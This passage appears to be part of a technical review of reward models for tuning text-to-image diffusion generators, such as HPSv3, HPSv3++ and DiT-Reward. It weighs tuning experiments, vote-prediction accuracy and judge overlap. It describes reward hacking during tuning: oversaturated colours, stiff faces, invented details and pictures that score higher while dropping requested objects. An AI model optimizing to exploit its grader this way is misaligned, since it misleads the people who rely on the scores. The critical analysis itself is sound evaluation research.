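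The best evidence about their errors comes from a tuning experiment. Yang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on each reward with matched settings. Two vision-language models, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, graded the results out of 10 at 18 checkpoints.

| Judge | Untuned generator | Tuned on HPSv3 (average) | Tuned on DiT-Reward (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
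| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

By GPT-5's grades, tuning on HPSv3 made the generator slightly worse on average. Tuning on DiT-Reward did better on quality, realism and detail, but the generator followed prompts less closely late in training. DiT-Reward's own score for the generator rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after GPT-5's grades had peaked.

Visible reward hacking appeared in both runs around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and faced the viewer, invented details accumulated, and pictures drifted toward one style. HPSv3 also tended to raise saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward gave muted colors and faces that didn't belong in the picture. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the backbones and their pretraining, which seems right, since the votes were the same. The shared faults may come from the votes, but they could also come from the generator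 or Flow-GRPO, which were also the same. Scoring each run's images with the other reward would show whether DiT-Reward's score falls when HPSv3 oversaturates a picture, but the paper doesn't report such scores.

### Claims of less reward hacking

Ma and colleagues also ran a comparison that could have tested the older rewards against HPSv3 directly. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO, once with each of ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 as the reward, using the same default settings. They report that all four rewards improved the images, but that HPSv3 gave more natural color, smoother lighting and fewer distortions, while HPS v2 often added meaningless accessories, objects the prompt didn't mention and spots of light. They conclude that HPSv3 leads to less reward hacking.

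Ma and colleagues reached this conclusion by looking at example images. They report no human votes or held-out scores for the four generators, and they built the reward that came out best. Tuning for the same number of iterations also doesn't guarantee equally strong optimization, so HPSv3's generator may have moved less far from the original. The flaws they describe in HPS v2's images fit the bright, busy style that other groups have found after tuning on it. But Yang and colleagues' run shows that HPSv3 can also cause oversaturation when tuning goes on long enough.

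*HPSv3* reports a user study in which HPSv3 beat ImageReward 87% of the time. In that study, the reward model first chose the best of four generators for each prompt and then repeatedly picked and refined that generator's images. The study didn't change any generator's weights, so the 87% is weak evidence about reward hacking during tuning.

*HPSv3++* reports a human comparison of two versions of Qwen-Image, one tuned on HPSv3 and the other on HPSv3++. Twelve annotators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The paper also reports that the visual difference was less obvious with milder tuning settings, so the result applies mainly to aggressive tuning.

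The same paper scored generators with older rewards as tuning went on. The table shows its results for FLUX.1-dev. (The GenEval scores start far above the 0.63 that other papers give for the same generator, so only changes within the table are meaningful.)

| Training reward | Step | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2769 | 6.002 | 0.2705 | 0.870 |
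| HPSv3 | 200 | 0.3022 | 6.164 | 0.2708 | 0.893 |
| HPSv3 | 500 | 0.3293 | 6.508 | 0.2629 | 0.825 |
| HPSv3++ | 200 | 0.3064 | 6.229 | 0.2704 | 0.887 |
| HPSv3++ | 500 | 0.3267 | 6.411 | 0.2459 | 0.903 |

Between steps 200 and 500 of tuning on HPSv3, GenEval fell by nearly 7 points while HPS v2 and the aesthetic score kept rising. A researcher who held out HPS v2 because its CLIP backbone differs from HPSv3's Qwen2-VL would have seen steady improvement. HPSv3's training mixture includes 250,000 pairs from HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPS v2, so both models may favor vivid pictures. The images may also have become more attractive while losing requested objects. At step 500, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor ranked the HPSv3-tuned generator above the HPSv3++-tuned one, while GenEval ranked them in the opposite order. CLIPScore, which is not trained on human votes, had fallen for both.

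### Older votes as a standard

HPSv3++ predicts 86.7% of HPDv3's votes, almost 10 points more than HPSv3. On ImageReward's test set it scores 66.0%, slightly below HPSv3's 66.8%. The original ImageReward scored 65.1% in 2023, so larger backbones and new votes have added less than two points in three years. The most likely reason is noise in the votes. The original ImageReward already agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, and beyond that level of agreement the test set can hardly distinguish a good reward model from a better one.

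HPSv3++'s 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test set equals PickScore's own figure, but the two scores are probably not comparable. Ma and colleagues report 72.8% for HPSv3 on this set, while Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released HPSv3 with PickScore's official scoring method. *HPSv3++* lists HPSv3 at 72.2%, so it probably doesn't follow the official method either. By the official method, PickScore leads HPSv3 by 5.4 points and DiT-Reward by 3.8, although both newer models learned from 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

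The gain on HPDv3 should also be interpreted with care. A first stage of training on the new votes left accuracy on HPDv3 at 76.5%, and a second stage raised it to 86.7%. According to the main description, the second stage used human votes only on Qwen-Image pictures. It also trained the model to rank pictures from generators of different ability, using images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image without votes. HPDv3's pairs mostly compare images from different generators, so HPSv3++ may have improved partly by recognizing which picture came from the stronger generator. That skill predicts many votes but doesn't help to judge two pictures from the same tuned model. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

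Older rewards remain useful for ranking whole generators. Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators with each model and measured the Spearman correlation with human rankings, where 1 means identical orders. HPSv3 reached 0.94, HPS v2 0.87, PickScore 0.81, ImageReward 0.77 and plain CLIP 0.30. The aesthetic predictor reached 0.76 without using the prompts, so much of this ranking reflects how good the images look overall.

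### A new common backbone

Vision-language models now serve both as rewards for tuning generators and as judges of the results. For *HPSv3++*, Qwen-Image made the pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B filtered the prompts and helped filter the votes, and Qwen3-VL-8B became the reward model. Hong and colleagues' artifact reward and Guo and colleagues' judge were also Qwen models. If a developer tunes a generator on HPSv3 and uses a Qwen model to grade the result, the reward and the judge may share errors from pretraining, much as two CLIP rewards do. The Qwen versions have different weights, so they are less closely related than PickScore and HPS v2.

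Training on votes can also make models from the same family judge images differently. On Guo and colleagues' anti-aesthetic prompts, Qwen3-VL agreed well with people, while HPSv3, built on the older Qwen2-VL, usually chose the wrong picture. An untuned vision-language model may therefore catch errors that a reward model with a related backbone learned from votes. These studies did not measure how many errors the two kinds of model share.

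Yang and colleagues chose two judges from outside the Qwen family, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which agreed that DiT-Reward produced the better generator. Gehrmann's comparison of judges from these two companies suggests that such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither company publishes its training data, so outsiders can't trace common sources as they can for HPSv3.

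Diffusion-based rewards create a different link, between the judge and the generator. Yang and colleagues' reward model and the generator they tuned both started as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They consider this an advantage, since language model developers often build the reward model from the same pretrained network as the model they are tuning. It is a risk for held-out testing, because a reward model made from the same weights may fail to penalize a flaw that Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned in pretraining. DiT-Reward also still uses CLIP, since one of its three frozen text encoders is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14.
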